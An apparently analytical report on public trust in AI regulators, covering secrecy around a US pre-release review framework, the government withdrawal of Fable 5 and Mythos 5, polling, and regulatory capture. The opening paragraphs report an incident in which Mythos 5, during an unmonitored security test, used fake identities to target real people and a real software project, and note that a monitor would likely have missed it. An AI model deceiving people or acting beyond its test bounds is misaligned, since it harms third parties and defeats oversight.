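Coverage differed over what the model and the institute had each done. Liu and Gold's (2026) CNN article, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, called the incident the latest case of a model "going rogue". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) blamed the institute, writing on his blog that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* credited the institute with uncovering behaviour that developers had not anticipated.

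Some of the coverage was wrong on points that bear directly on trust. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Used Fake Identities to Trick Real People* said the tests "remained closely monitored", which AISI's report contradicts. Eastern Eye wrote that researchers halted the exercise after about an hour, but that hour is counted from the alarm, which came three days after the activity started. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) called the October findings a "joint review" by AISI and Anthropic, although the two published separate analyses. The first two errors make AISI look more competent than it was, and the third makes it look less independent than it was.

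Even accurate reporting can be hard to follow. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) says that Anthropic's systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, and a few paragraphs later that one of its monitors would probably have missed it. Järviniemi and colleagues' report shows that these statements concern different incidents, and that the monitor's likely failure relates to one in Anthropic's own testing. Few newspaper readers will look that up, which weakens the assumption that people understand what overseers disclose.

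The experts were kinder to AISI than one might expect given the facts about monitoring. Schneier called it "a good group" and was much harder on the companies. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, called the experiment good science and the disclosure the right decision, but said purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was blunter: "You just don't test without monitoring." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the language of rogue AI because, she said, it draws attention away from the people who set up the test.

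These experts disagree about how alarming the model's behaviour was. Hobbhahn considers it extremely serious, while Mitchell thinks that someone who asks a system to hack should expect it to hack. There is less dispute about AISI's own conduct, which a citizen can judge without settling the argument about the model. AISI was not fully open here either, since it declined Scientific American's requests for an interview.

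### The American framework

AISI published its incident report on 4 August 2026. That day, White House officials met leading AI companies to discuss the government's new framework for reviewing advanced models before release. They told the companies that they would not make the framework public, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials had told the American testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented a new executive order. Later that month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two senior White House officials about the instruction.

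Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the Trump administration's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is deciding which companies may release their products without oversight from Congress or the public. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to hand over the key documents, despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

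Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter of 30 October in which the government refused to release records on the framework. The government found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order, and the other 28 are messages telling developers which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal deliberations.

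Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A list of organisations with early access to a model that is good at hacking would help anyone trying to steal it, and detailed test criteria could help a developer train a model to pass. It is harder to see why the public should not know in general terms what companies are asked to do under the framework, or its legal basis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares it with banking, where outside auditors know how regulators define a violation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Because Americans for Responsible Innovation wants stronger oversight of AI and Thierer worries about too much of it, their agreement about the secrecy carries more weight than agreement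 between allies would.

AISI's handling of one failure suggests a middle course between secrecy and full disclosure. It published its findings with sensitive details removed and offered the full transcripts to an outside reviewer. The comparison with the White House is not exact, because the White House withheld the rules of a whole programme.

Secrecy also makes a clean record much less informative. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 30% chance that an overseer is careless, and that in any year a careless overseer has a 30% chance of a serious incident and a careful one 10%. A reported incident should raise the citizen's estimate that the overseer is careless to 56%. If the overseer discloses nine incidents out of ten, a year without a report should lower the estimate to about 26%. If it discloses one in ten, a year without a report should leave the estimate just under 30%. Someone who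 only counts reported incidents will think worse of an open overseer than of a secretive one that had the same number of incidents, which gives every overseer a reason to disclose less.

No one knows whether the secrecy has reduced public trust in the American government. CBS News found in September that nearly two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, but the question did not mention the framework. Most respondents had probably never heard of it, so its secrecy is unlikely to have affected their answers.

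Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a voluntary review, or even say that one took place. This secrecy may become a problem when officials need people to believe them. If they announce that a model is safe, citizens won't be able to check the standard it met and will have to rely on their general opinion of the government's honesty. Some companies also lack information about the reviews. Semafor reports that firms that were not briefed may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

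## Independence from politicians and from industry

Large majorities want an "independent" body to oversee AI, but pollsters seldom say whom it should be independent of. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports a survey from spring 2024 in which majorities in all 11 countries favoured an independent authority for generative AI (systems that produce text or images). Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Some respondents may have wanted a body that politicians cannot control, and others one that companies cannot influence.

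Politicians can influence an overseer if they can rewrite its task, cut its budget or overrule its findings, and companies can do so if it needs their goodwill, information or former staff to do its work. Some political control is desirable, because input legitimacy, in Scharpf's sense, requires elected people to set a regulator's purposes. Many countries let politicians make the rules but keep them out of individual cases. The institutes that test AI models for the British and American governments have little such protection. Britain's AISI moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, and America's CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss.

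### Confidence follows the presidency

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults on the Pew Research Center's probability panel, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. It found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That small rise is the net result of two larger shifts in opposite directions. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and count people who lean toward a party as members of it.

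| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026. Between the two surveys, doubt about the government fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats. If about 2,000 people from each party answered each time, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than 4 points.

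In both years, supporters of the party out of power were more doubtful, most likely because many people were judging whoever governs. A general loss of confidence in AI, or an obvious decline in the government's competence, would have moved both parties in the same direction.

That judgement need not come from party loyalty. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his administration has argued that rules slow innovation, so a Democrat who wanted those rules had a policy reason to lose confidence. Republicans' views are harder to explain this way, because they gained confidence in the government as a regulator while it was cutting regulation, although some may think light regulation is more effective. Pew's figures can't separate party loyalty from agreement with policy.

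The figures for companies moved in the same directions, but less. The parties were one point apart on companies in 2024 and 12 points apart in 2026, even though the companies had not changed hands. Some Democrats may have come to see technology executives as Trump's allies. Over the same period, the gap between the parties on the government swung by 29 points, more than twice as much as the gap on companies, so most of that change probably reflected views of the government itself.

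Partisanship explains only part of the doubt. Even with their own party in the White House, 54% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence. A federal overseer would therefore start with a sceptical majority under any president, and each change of party would raise some citizens' confidence and lower others'.

The US institute now called CAISI has already had its remit changed by a new government. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute to develop tests and guidelines for safe AI. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, removed "safety" from its name and directed it to serve as industry's contact point in the government, concentrate on national security risks, assess rival countries' AI systems, and help resist foreign regulation that the administration considered a burden on American companies. In Britain, a Labour government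 inherited an institute founded by Conservatives and in February 2025 changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name, but kept the testing of advanced models at the centre of its work.

Few Americans are likely to have heard of the change in the institute's remit, so it probably didn't affect Pew's figures. The change matters more when the institute needs to warn the public about a model. If people judge the institute as they judge the government, one party's supporters would trust the warning less, and which party that was would depend on the last election. Nobody has tested this with a real or invented warning.

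Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% of adults in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought that either major party had an advantage on the issue. An overseer would therefore gain little trust by passing from one party's control to the other's. One person interviewed, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted, although four months earlier it had forced one of them to take two models off the market.

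### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5, which AISI tested the following month, was available only to selected users, while Fable 5 offered the public the same abilities with more safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's employees, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

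The government cited national security. Anthropic said the letter contained no details, and that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws. It said that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government held every developer to this standard, nobody could release a new model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government did not publish evidence that would have let outsiders check its account.

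Outsiders also had reason to suspect another motive. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, recalls that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether export law covers such an order. A Biden administration rule would have brought the models' underlying files under export control, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

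Anthropic would have received the same order whether the government was responding to a dangerous jailbreak or acting on a grudge, so the order is poor evidence of either. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that is very critical of Trump, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly that no statute limits the power. Under such a system, it argues, a president could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model and refuse it to the Democrats, or delay one company's release while a rival his family had invested in went ahead. The think tank does not allege that either has happened.

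The testing institute's parent department issued the order, and Anthropic says the US government had taken part in tests of Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A published assessment from testers whom the commerce secretary could not overrule would have shown citizens whether the jailbreak was serious. Instead, officials told the institute that same month to stop publishing its assessments. Independence from politicians is justified even if politicians usually act in good faith, because citizens cannot tell when they don't.

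The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to give federal agencies its most advanced models for testing before release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

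By then the order had affected another developer. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this, and in early July the government cleared a wider launch. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". The institute complains that the government has published no threshold for what counts as failing to cooperate.

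Axios' *AI+ Government* called these interventions a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House opposes regulation in general but intervenes company by company without clear rules. A few days before the order, Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) had already argued that the administration prefers broad executive discretion to ordinary rulemaking. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the result as the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

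### Final say without much trust

During the dispute, from 18 to 29 June, the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 30% trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether an AI model is safe, and 14% trusted Anthropic more. Among Republicans, 38% trusted the government more and 9% trusted Anthropic more. Democrats also chose the government more often than Anthropic, although their party was out of power and Anthropic had defied Trump.

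Verasight describes this as Americans trusting the government twice as much as Anthropic. The ratio is correct, but 56% of respondents chose neither. Some of them presumably had no opinion about Anthropic, since Gottfried and colleagues found that only 6% of adults used its chatbot, Claude. The 30% who chose the government is also consistent with Pew's finding that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, which leaves at most 33% with more confidence.

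Verasight also asked who should have final authority when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. 49% chose the government and 15% chose the companies. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) chose the government at almost the same rate, so support must have been lower among people who belong to neither party.

At least 19% of adults gave the government the final say without trusting its judgment more than Anthropic's. Many Democrats probably wanted the government to decide despite having little confidence in it. Based on Pew's February figures, at most 26% of Democrats had real confidence in the government on AI, but four months later 53% wanted it to have the final say. The comparison is rough because the samples and dates differ, but it implies that about half of the Democrats who gave the government the final say had little confidence in it.

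This is the difference between trust and perceived legitimacy. Confidence in the government as a regulator changed with the presidency, but the belief that the government should decide was equally common in both parties, even during a dispute that Trump had personally taken up. In Easton's terms, the first resembles specific support and the second diffuse support. However, the 49% may reflect opposition to the alternative more than attachment to the government. Companies would have had the final say on the safety of their own products, and many people object to anyone being a judge in their own case. In Verasight's April survey, about a quarter of voters wanted an independent third party to be responsible for safety, and some of them might have preferred such a body here too.

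In the same June survey, 81% agreed that the government should have the authority to block an AI system it finds to be a risk. The share who would give the government the final say in a dispute was 32 points lower. The question about blocking is worded as if the government's finding were correct, which is what Anthropic contested. People seem more willing to let the government act on a danger than to let it decide, over a company's objection, whether the danger exists.

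Western Standard's *POLL* describes an Angus Reid Institute survey in which 68% of Canadians wanted governments to regulate AI and technology companies heavily, even if that slowed development, but 74% thought no government was equipped to keep up with the technology. This doubt is more about governments' speed than their motives, so making a regulator independent of politicians would do little to reduce it. To keep up, a regulator would need better staff and earlier access to models, both of which would bring it closer to industry.

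### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest because industry influenced the people who made it. This excludes bad rules that officials devised by themselves and good rules that companies lobbied for. The term is often used more loosely, as an insult for any contact between regulators and companies.

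In the classic account of regulatory capture, which the American economist George Stigler published in 1971, established companies welcome excessive regulation, such as strict licensing, because it keeps out new competitors. Later work added the opposite case, in which companies get weak rules, weak enforcement or no rules. Both are possible in AI. A large developer might support costly safety tests that small rivals can't afford, or it might persuade officials to leave the tests voluntary.

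Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were American, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most worried about weak or absent regulation rather than excessive rules. In 15 interviews, experts said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, meaning which problems officials discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and influence through academic research in 10. Yet most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy at that time.

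The interviews also show why people who agree on the facts can disagree about capture. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. Nearly all mentioned preventing harm, but some added innovation or competitiveness. People with different goals could therefore disagree about whether an official who relaxes a testing rule to help American companies compete with China is serving the public interest. Companies can also exploit this uncertainty. Wei and colleagues doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly those from business figures who would gain if the regulation failed.

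*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely in AI than in many other industries because innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated and companies know much more than regulators. Officials who know they lack expertise seek it from companies that have a stake in the outcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, points out that this can happen without corruption. It adds that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies, who all stand to lose from AI, could also push a regulator toward rules that protect their incomes.

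### Twenty-seven patterns of influence

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to catalogue how companies influence AI policy. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation, compared them with research on industries such as tobacco and oil, and arrived at 27 patterns in five groups:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political donations
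- conflicts of interest, such as officials who own shares in the companies or move to jobs there
- market pressure, such as industry groups that set technical standards without outsiders
- evasion of the law, such as ignoring copyright or retaliating against whistleblowers
- influence over public debate and research, such as funding studies or exaggerating what a technology can do

They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from the stories the group had collected for its meetings. For the other 75, they searched Google News around the dates of the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. They kept only Reuters articles, filtered the titles for words such as "OpenAI", "summit" and "regulation", and sampled from the rest. Two people read each article, recorded the patterns they saw,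 and discussed any differences until they agreed.

The result was 249 instances. The most common concerned public debate and evasion of the law, and the most frequent argument in industry's favour was that regulation stifles innovation. Of the ten cases in which people moved between government and industry, six were American, three British and one French. In four of the ten, an official still held a stake in a company while in office.

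These numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. The group's own collection yielded about 3.2 instances per article and Reuters about 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the group's articles but only 3% of those from Reuters. The two readers' first judgements also differed a lot. In 35 of the 100 articles, they had recorded no patterns in common before they talked. The list can still be useful, since a pattern can exist however often reporters mention it, but the count of 249 doesn't measure how common capture is or whether it is growing.

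The study also uses "capture" much more broadly than Wei and colleagues do. It counts a chief executive exaggerating a model's abilities or complaining about unfair rules as capture, even if no official notices. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or how the patterns affected regulation. Their list is best read as a guide to where to look for capture, and their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes further than their evidence.

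### What the public suspects

The clearest evidence of perceived capture, the belief that an overseer serves the industry, comes from Britain. According to Parker, 84% of adults in the Ada Lovelace Institute's late 2025 poll worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public's when regulating AI. TechRound reported the same figure for a narrower worry, that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies first.

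People can be concerned about something without believing that it happens. Someone who thinks that ministers are usually honest could still worry that they will favour an industry they hope will produce growth, and few people would tell a pollster that the prospect doesn't concern them. The question was also about the government as a whole, so it doesn't measure suspicion of AISI. Only 51% of respondents in the same poll said that they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, so at least a third were concerned about the government's priorities without saying that they distrusted the companies. Their worry seems to be mainly about ministers.

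Independence from politicians can strengthen or weaken independence from industry. If people think companies get their way by persuading ministers, they are likely to see a regulator that ministers control as open to industry influence, and one that ministers cannot direct as better protected. But a regulator that does not answer to elected politicians may spend nearly all its time with the companies it regulates and rarely hear from the public.

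Many Americans are suspicious of AI companies that ask for regulation. In Verasight's June survey, 43% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were genuine attempts to protect the public, and 48% gave neither answer. The suspicion is consistent with Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. A developer therefore looks reckless if it opposes a safety law and self-interested if it supports one. This is also a problem for legislators, because a developer's endorsement can help a bill pass while giving citizens a reason to doubt the regulator it creates.

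### When belief and fact come apart

Real and perceived capture can occur together or separately. Regulators of other industries provide clearer examples than the AI institutes because they have longer records.

| | The public suspects capture | The public does not suspect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry influence has distorted policy** | The US offshore oil regulator after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill | The US aviation regulator before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes |
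| **It has not** | Health agencies that some parents accuse of hiding a link between vaccines and autism | The US drug regulator when it kept thalidomide off the market |

Before the Deepwater Horizon spill, investigators had already found staff at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, accepting gifts from the oil companies they dealt with. After the spill, the agency became a standard example of regulatory capture, and the government broke it up. Some scholars, however, put more blame on the agency's conflicting duties to collect revenue from drilling and make drilling safe. An AI institute would face the same accusation of capture if a leak revealed that it had softened a report on a developer's model at the developer's request.

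The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a committee of the House of Representatives later listed Boeing's influence over the agency's oversight among the causes. Before the crashes, few passengers had any reason to think about who had certified their plane. A regulator's lack of independence does the most harm when the public still trusts it, because nobody presses for a remedy. In AI, this would happen if a safety institution softened a report and nobody leaked the fact. Opinion polls would show high trust and could not detect the problem.

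Some parents believe that health agencies conceal a link between vaccines and autism to protect drug companies. Large studies in several countries have found no such link, so the agencies had no such harm to conceal, even if drug companies influenced them on other matters. An AI institute could attract similar suspicion if it hired from OpenAI and then accurately reported that an OpenAI model had passed its tests. This suspicion does damage when it leads people to ignore a sound warning or reassurance. Whether people who think industry has captured an overseer are also less willing to accept its decisions is a separate empirical question. The answer would help show how far distrust of developers spreads.

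The American drug regulator's refusal to approve thalidomide shows that heavy pressure from industry does not always lead to capture. In 1960 and 1961, the manufacturer pressed Frances Kelsey, the official responsible, and her superiors to approve the drug. She kept asking for better evidence of its safety until doctors in other countries connected it with severe birth defects, and she became a national hero. Most of the patterns that Birhane and colleagues list would have shown an observer in 1961 only that the company was trying to influence the regulator. An AI overseer could earn a similar reputation by delaying a popular model on evidence that later proved right, but only if it had the power to delay models.

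Citizens can rarely tell which of these situations they are in. Polls can measure suspicion, but detecting actual capture requires records of meetings, drafts and job offers. Most information about industry's influence is not public, which is partly why Wei and colleagues chose to interview experts. Whether or not people suspect the American or British institute today, they are mostly guessing from how it looks.

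### Why overseers need the companies

Those who defend close contact with industry argue that an overseer cut off from it would be incompetent. The argument has two premises:

- Nobody can test a model before its release unless the developer provides it, often with the safety filters switched off.
- Many of the people who know how to run such tests work for developers or used to.

Both are largely true today. Wei and colleagues partly accept the conclusion, calling some industry participation inevitable and desirable because it gives regulators information and technical skill. In Mayer and colleagues' account of trust, an institute that refused to hire any former OpenAI employee might seem to have more integrity, but it would have less ability.

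Contact with industry is therefore weak evidence of capture. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 30% chance that an institute is captured. If 90% of captured institutes and 80% of honest ones would hire senior staff from developers, news of such a hire should raise the citizen's suspicion only to about 33%. Suppressing a damaging report is much stronger evidence. If 20% of captured institutes and 1% of honest ones would do it in a given year, evidence that it happened should raise the suspicion from 30% to about 90%. An institute that publishes findings that embarrass the company it relies on gives evidence against capture. AISI did this with Mythos 5, although that report was also an account of its own accident.

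The argument shows that overseers need access and skilled staff, but not that they must get them on the present terms. While access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can delay handing over its next model, and the staff of AISI or CAISI will know this even if nobody makes a threat. The European Union's AI Office also needs information from developers, but it can demand it. Legal powers of access reduce dependence on industry without reducing contact with it. They would not protect an overseer from politicians. AISI lost access to new models for 17 days in the autumn because of a request from the White House, not because a developer objected to its work.

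Independent staffing is harder to secure by law. A government can make officials sell their shares, keep them from working on a former employer's models, and impose a waiting period before they take a job in the industry. Wei and colleagues also recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society with funding that does not come from companies. These measures cost money, and strict rules may deter good candidates whom developers would pay far more. CAISSI's $10 million a year would not cover many salaries at that level.

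Rules on shareholdings and job moves also do little about what Wei and colleagues call cultural capture, in which officials think as the industry does because they trained with its staff, admire them and share their assumptions. A tester who spent five years at a developer may sincerely think that a certain level of risk is normal. The obvious safeguard is to have people with other backgrounds, including critics of the industry, judge the same evidence. They can do that only if the overseer shares its results with them, and the American institute has stopped publishing its own.

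## Whether distrust of developers spreads to their regulators

If the public comes to see an overseer as the industry's partner, each scandal in the industry could cost the overseer some trust. This would be reputation spillover, in which people judge one body by what they think of another linked to it. The argument that AI regulators will suffer from it has four premises:

1. People distrust the developers.
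2. They see the regulators as close to the developers.
3. That closeness lowers their opinion of the regulators.
4. People with a low opinion of a regulator are less willing to accept its decisions.

If all four hold, a company could weaken its own regulator by misbehaving, even if the officials had done nothing wrong.

The rival argument is that developers' misconduct strengthens the regulator, because only public authorities have the legal power to restrain a company that won't restrain itself. For example, Alvanetta Alexander, a nurse quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026), said that companies that regulate themselves "regulate toward their own interest", so the government or a third party should step in.

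The two arguments conflict only if people stop wanting control when they lose faith in whoever would exercise it.

### How many people distrust the developers

Most people in the United States distrust AI developers. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,257 likely voters from 24 and 25 November 2025. In it, 70% distrusted the technology companies developing AI to give safety adequate priority, 12% trusted them and 19% were not sure. Distrust was 78% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans. Demand Progress is a progressive campaign group, and much of its questionnaire concerned a Republican bill to stop states from regulating AI. But respondents answered the trust question first, before reading any arguments, so the sponsor could influence their answers only through the question's wording. The Pew survey of February 2026 found somewhat less distrust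 of companies, at 59%.

Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes a survey of 1,566 registered voters that the polling firm co/efficient conducted by text message and landline from 2 to 4 May. Veleonis advises businesses on technology and public opinion, and co/efficient sells political messaging, so both gain if companies decide they have a trust problem. The survey named eight large technology companies and asked which one voters trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with 10%, while 59% chose none of them or were unsure. The 59% is a poor measure of distrust because it includes people with no opinion and may include people who trusted several of the companies equally.

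In the same survey, voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by an average margin of 20 points, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively, by margins of 20 to 42 points. Americans seem to dislike the companies they know mainly for AI or social media. They don't dislike every company that builds advanced AI, since Google is one of the largest developers. An agreement with Google might therefore damage public trust in a regulator less than an agreement with OpenAI would.

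Americans' doubts also extend beyond developers to businesses in general. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* cites a Bentley University and Gallup survey in which only 27% of adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) places distrust of ChatGPT and Gemini almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. Trust in both had risen over the past year in nearly every market it tracks. In Africa, South America and Asia, the share of people who trusted these brands exceeded the share who distrusted them by about 50 points on average. These figures probably overstate trust in the companies, since people can trust a chatbot without trusting its maker. Still, where most people like the industry's products, there is little distrust to spread to regulators, and a regulator might even benefit from being close to the companies.

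### Whether people see a link

In the Demand Progress survey, 78% of likely voters said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, and 6% said too little. Republicans (74%) and Democrats (81%) largely agreed. Many Britons worry that the government will favour the technology sector, which suggests a similar suspicion.

Neither question named a regulator. Respondents were probably picturing politicians and lobbyists, since few people know that America's testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. People who have never heard of the centre can't distrust it for its ties to OpenAI, so distrust is more likely to spread first to "the government" and then to any body that people see as part of it. A specialist institute might avoid this distrust until a journalist or politician describes its links to the companies during a scandal.

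### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Surveys can show whether people who distrust developers also distrust the government, and whether either kind of distrust is linked to support for regulation. The results of two studies appear to differ.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The survey measured trust in government, in AI companies and in AI itself, as well as support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. With the other kinds of trust and respondents' demographic traits held constant, each standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) of extra trust in government was associated with support that was 0.23 standard deviations higher for slowing AI and 0.20 higher for bans. Each standard deviation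 of extra trust in companies was associated with support that was 0.27 standard deviations lower for slowing AI and 0.11 lower for bans.

These results support the rival argument, since people who trusted companies less wanted more intervention. But people who trusted government less wanted less intervention, so spillover could still reduce support. We can roughly combine the two effects if we treat the associations as causal, which a single survey cannot establish. A scandal that lowered trust in companies by one standard deviation would raise support for slowing AI by 0.27. If spillover lowered trust in government by half as much, support would fall back by 0.5 × 0.23, or about 0.12, leaving a net gain of 0.15. Trust in government would have to fall further than trust in companies before support for slowing AI dropped below its starting point. For bans, the gain would disappear if trust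 in government fell just over half as much as trust in companies.

Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey found no significant link between support for regulating AI and trust in either government or technology firms. Their supplementary tables complicate this slightly. On a seven-point scale, people with high confidence in technology companies agreed that AI requires regulation 0.13 points more than people with low confidence did. The standard error was 0.08, so chance could easily explain the difference. An asterisk in the table marks the estimate as significant at the 5% level, but it is only 1.7 times its standard error and reaches the 10% level at best, so the main text is right not to count it. In a second analysis, which looked only at whether people agreed at all, those with high confidence in technology companies had about 30% higher odds of agreeing, a result that is significant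 at the 5% level. Trust in government had no clear link to support for regulation in either analysis.

The table compares the two studies. Correlations range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, and those shown here are not adjusted for other factors.

| | Bullock and colleagues | Lundgren and Tallberg |
|---|---|---|
| Country and date | United States, mid-2023 | Seven countries, December 2025 |
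| Companies in question | Those that build AI | Technology companies in general |
| Policy in question | Slowing AI development | Regulating AI |
| Correlation of support with trust in government | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of support with trust in companies | −0.41 | 0.04 |
| Correlation between the two kinds of trust | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The two studies agree about trust in government more than their conclusions suggest, since its unadjusted correlation with support is close to zero in both. Bullock and colleagues' positive link appears only after the adjustment for other kinds of trust. The effect of the adjustment can be approximated from the table. If trust in government and trust in companies are the only two factors, the adjusted link for government is

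(−0.05 − (−0.41 × 0.50)) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.155 / 0.75 ≈ 0.21,

which is close to the 0.23 from the full analysis. So among people who trust companies equally, those who trust the government more want more intervention. In practice, people who trust the government more usually trust companies more too, and the two tendencies cancel out.

Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government with three questions, but two of them asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is a belief about ability. When they used only the question that mentioned trust, the link with support for slowing AI fell from 0.23 to 0.09, and the link with support for bans fell from 0.20 to 0.09. Support for these policies may depend more on believing that regulation can work than on trusting those who would regulate.

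The real disagreement is over trust in companies, where the correlations are −0.41 and 0.04. Statistical adjustment cannot explain the gap, because neither figure is adjusted. The most likely reason is that the studies asked about different policies. Someone who trusts OpenAI can accept that AI needs rules, as cars do, and still oppose slowing it down. The studies also described the companies differently. "Technology companies" may bring Apple or Amazon to mind, whereas Bullock and colleagues asked whether the creators of large language models put safety ahead of profit. Answering no to that question comes close to saying that AI needs regulation.

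The choice of countries could also matter, because Lundgren and Tallberg estimated one relationship for all seven, and the average could hide a negative link in the United States. Analyzing their 2,012 American respondents separately would show whether it does. Timing is harder to assess. The presidency changed hands between the two surveys, and Americans' confidence in the government on AI tends to change when the presidency does.

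Neither study measured trust in an AI regulator, so neither tests spillover directly. Both found that people who distrust companies tend to distrust the government too. Spillover would produce this pattern, but so would some people distrusting most institutions, and only an experiment can separate these explanations.

### Does trust pass from institutions to AI?

Spillover depends on trust and distrust passing between things that people connect in their minds. Flanders and Nungsari tested a related idea, that people who trust institutions also think well of the technology those institutions are supposed to govern. They used provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. About 57% of the roughly 33,800 people who gave a definite answer said it was good.

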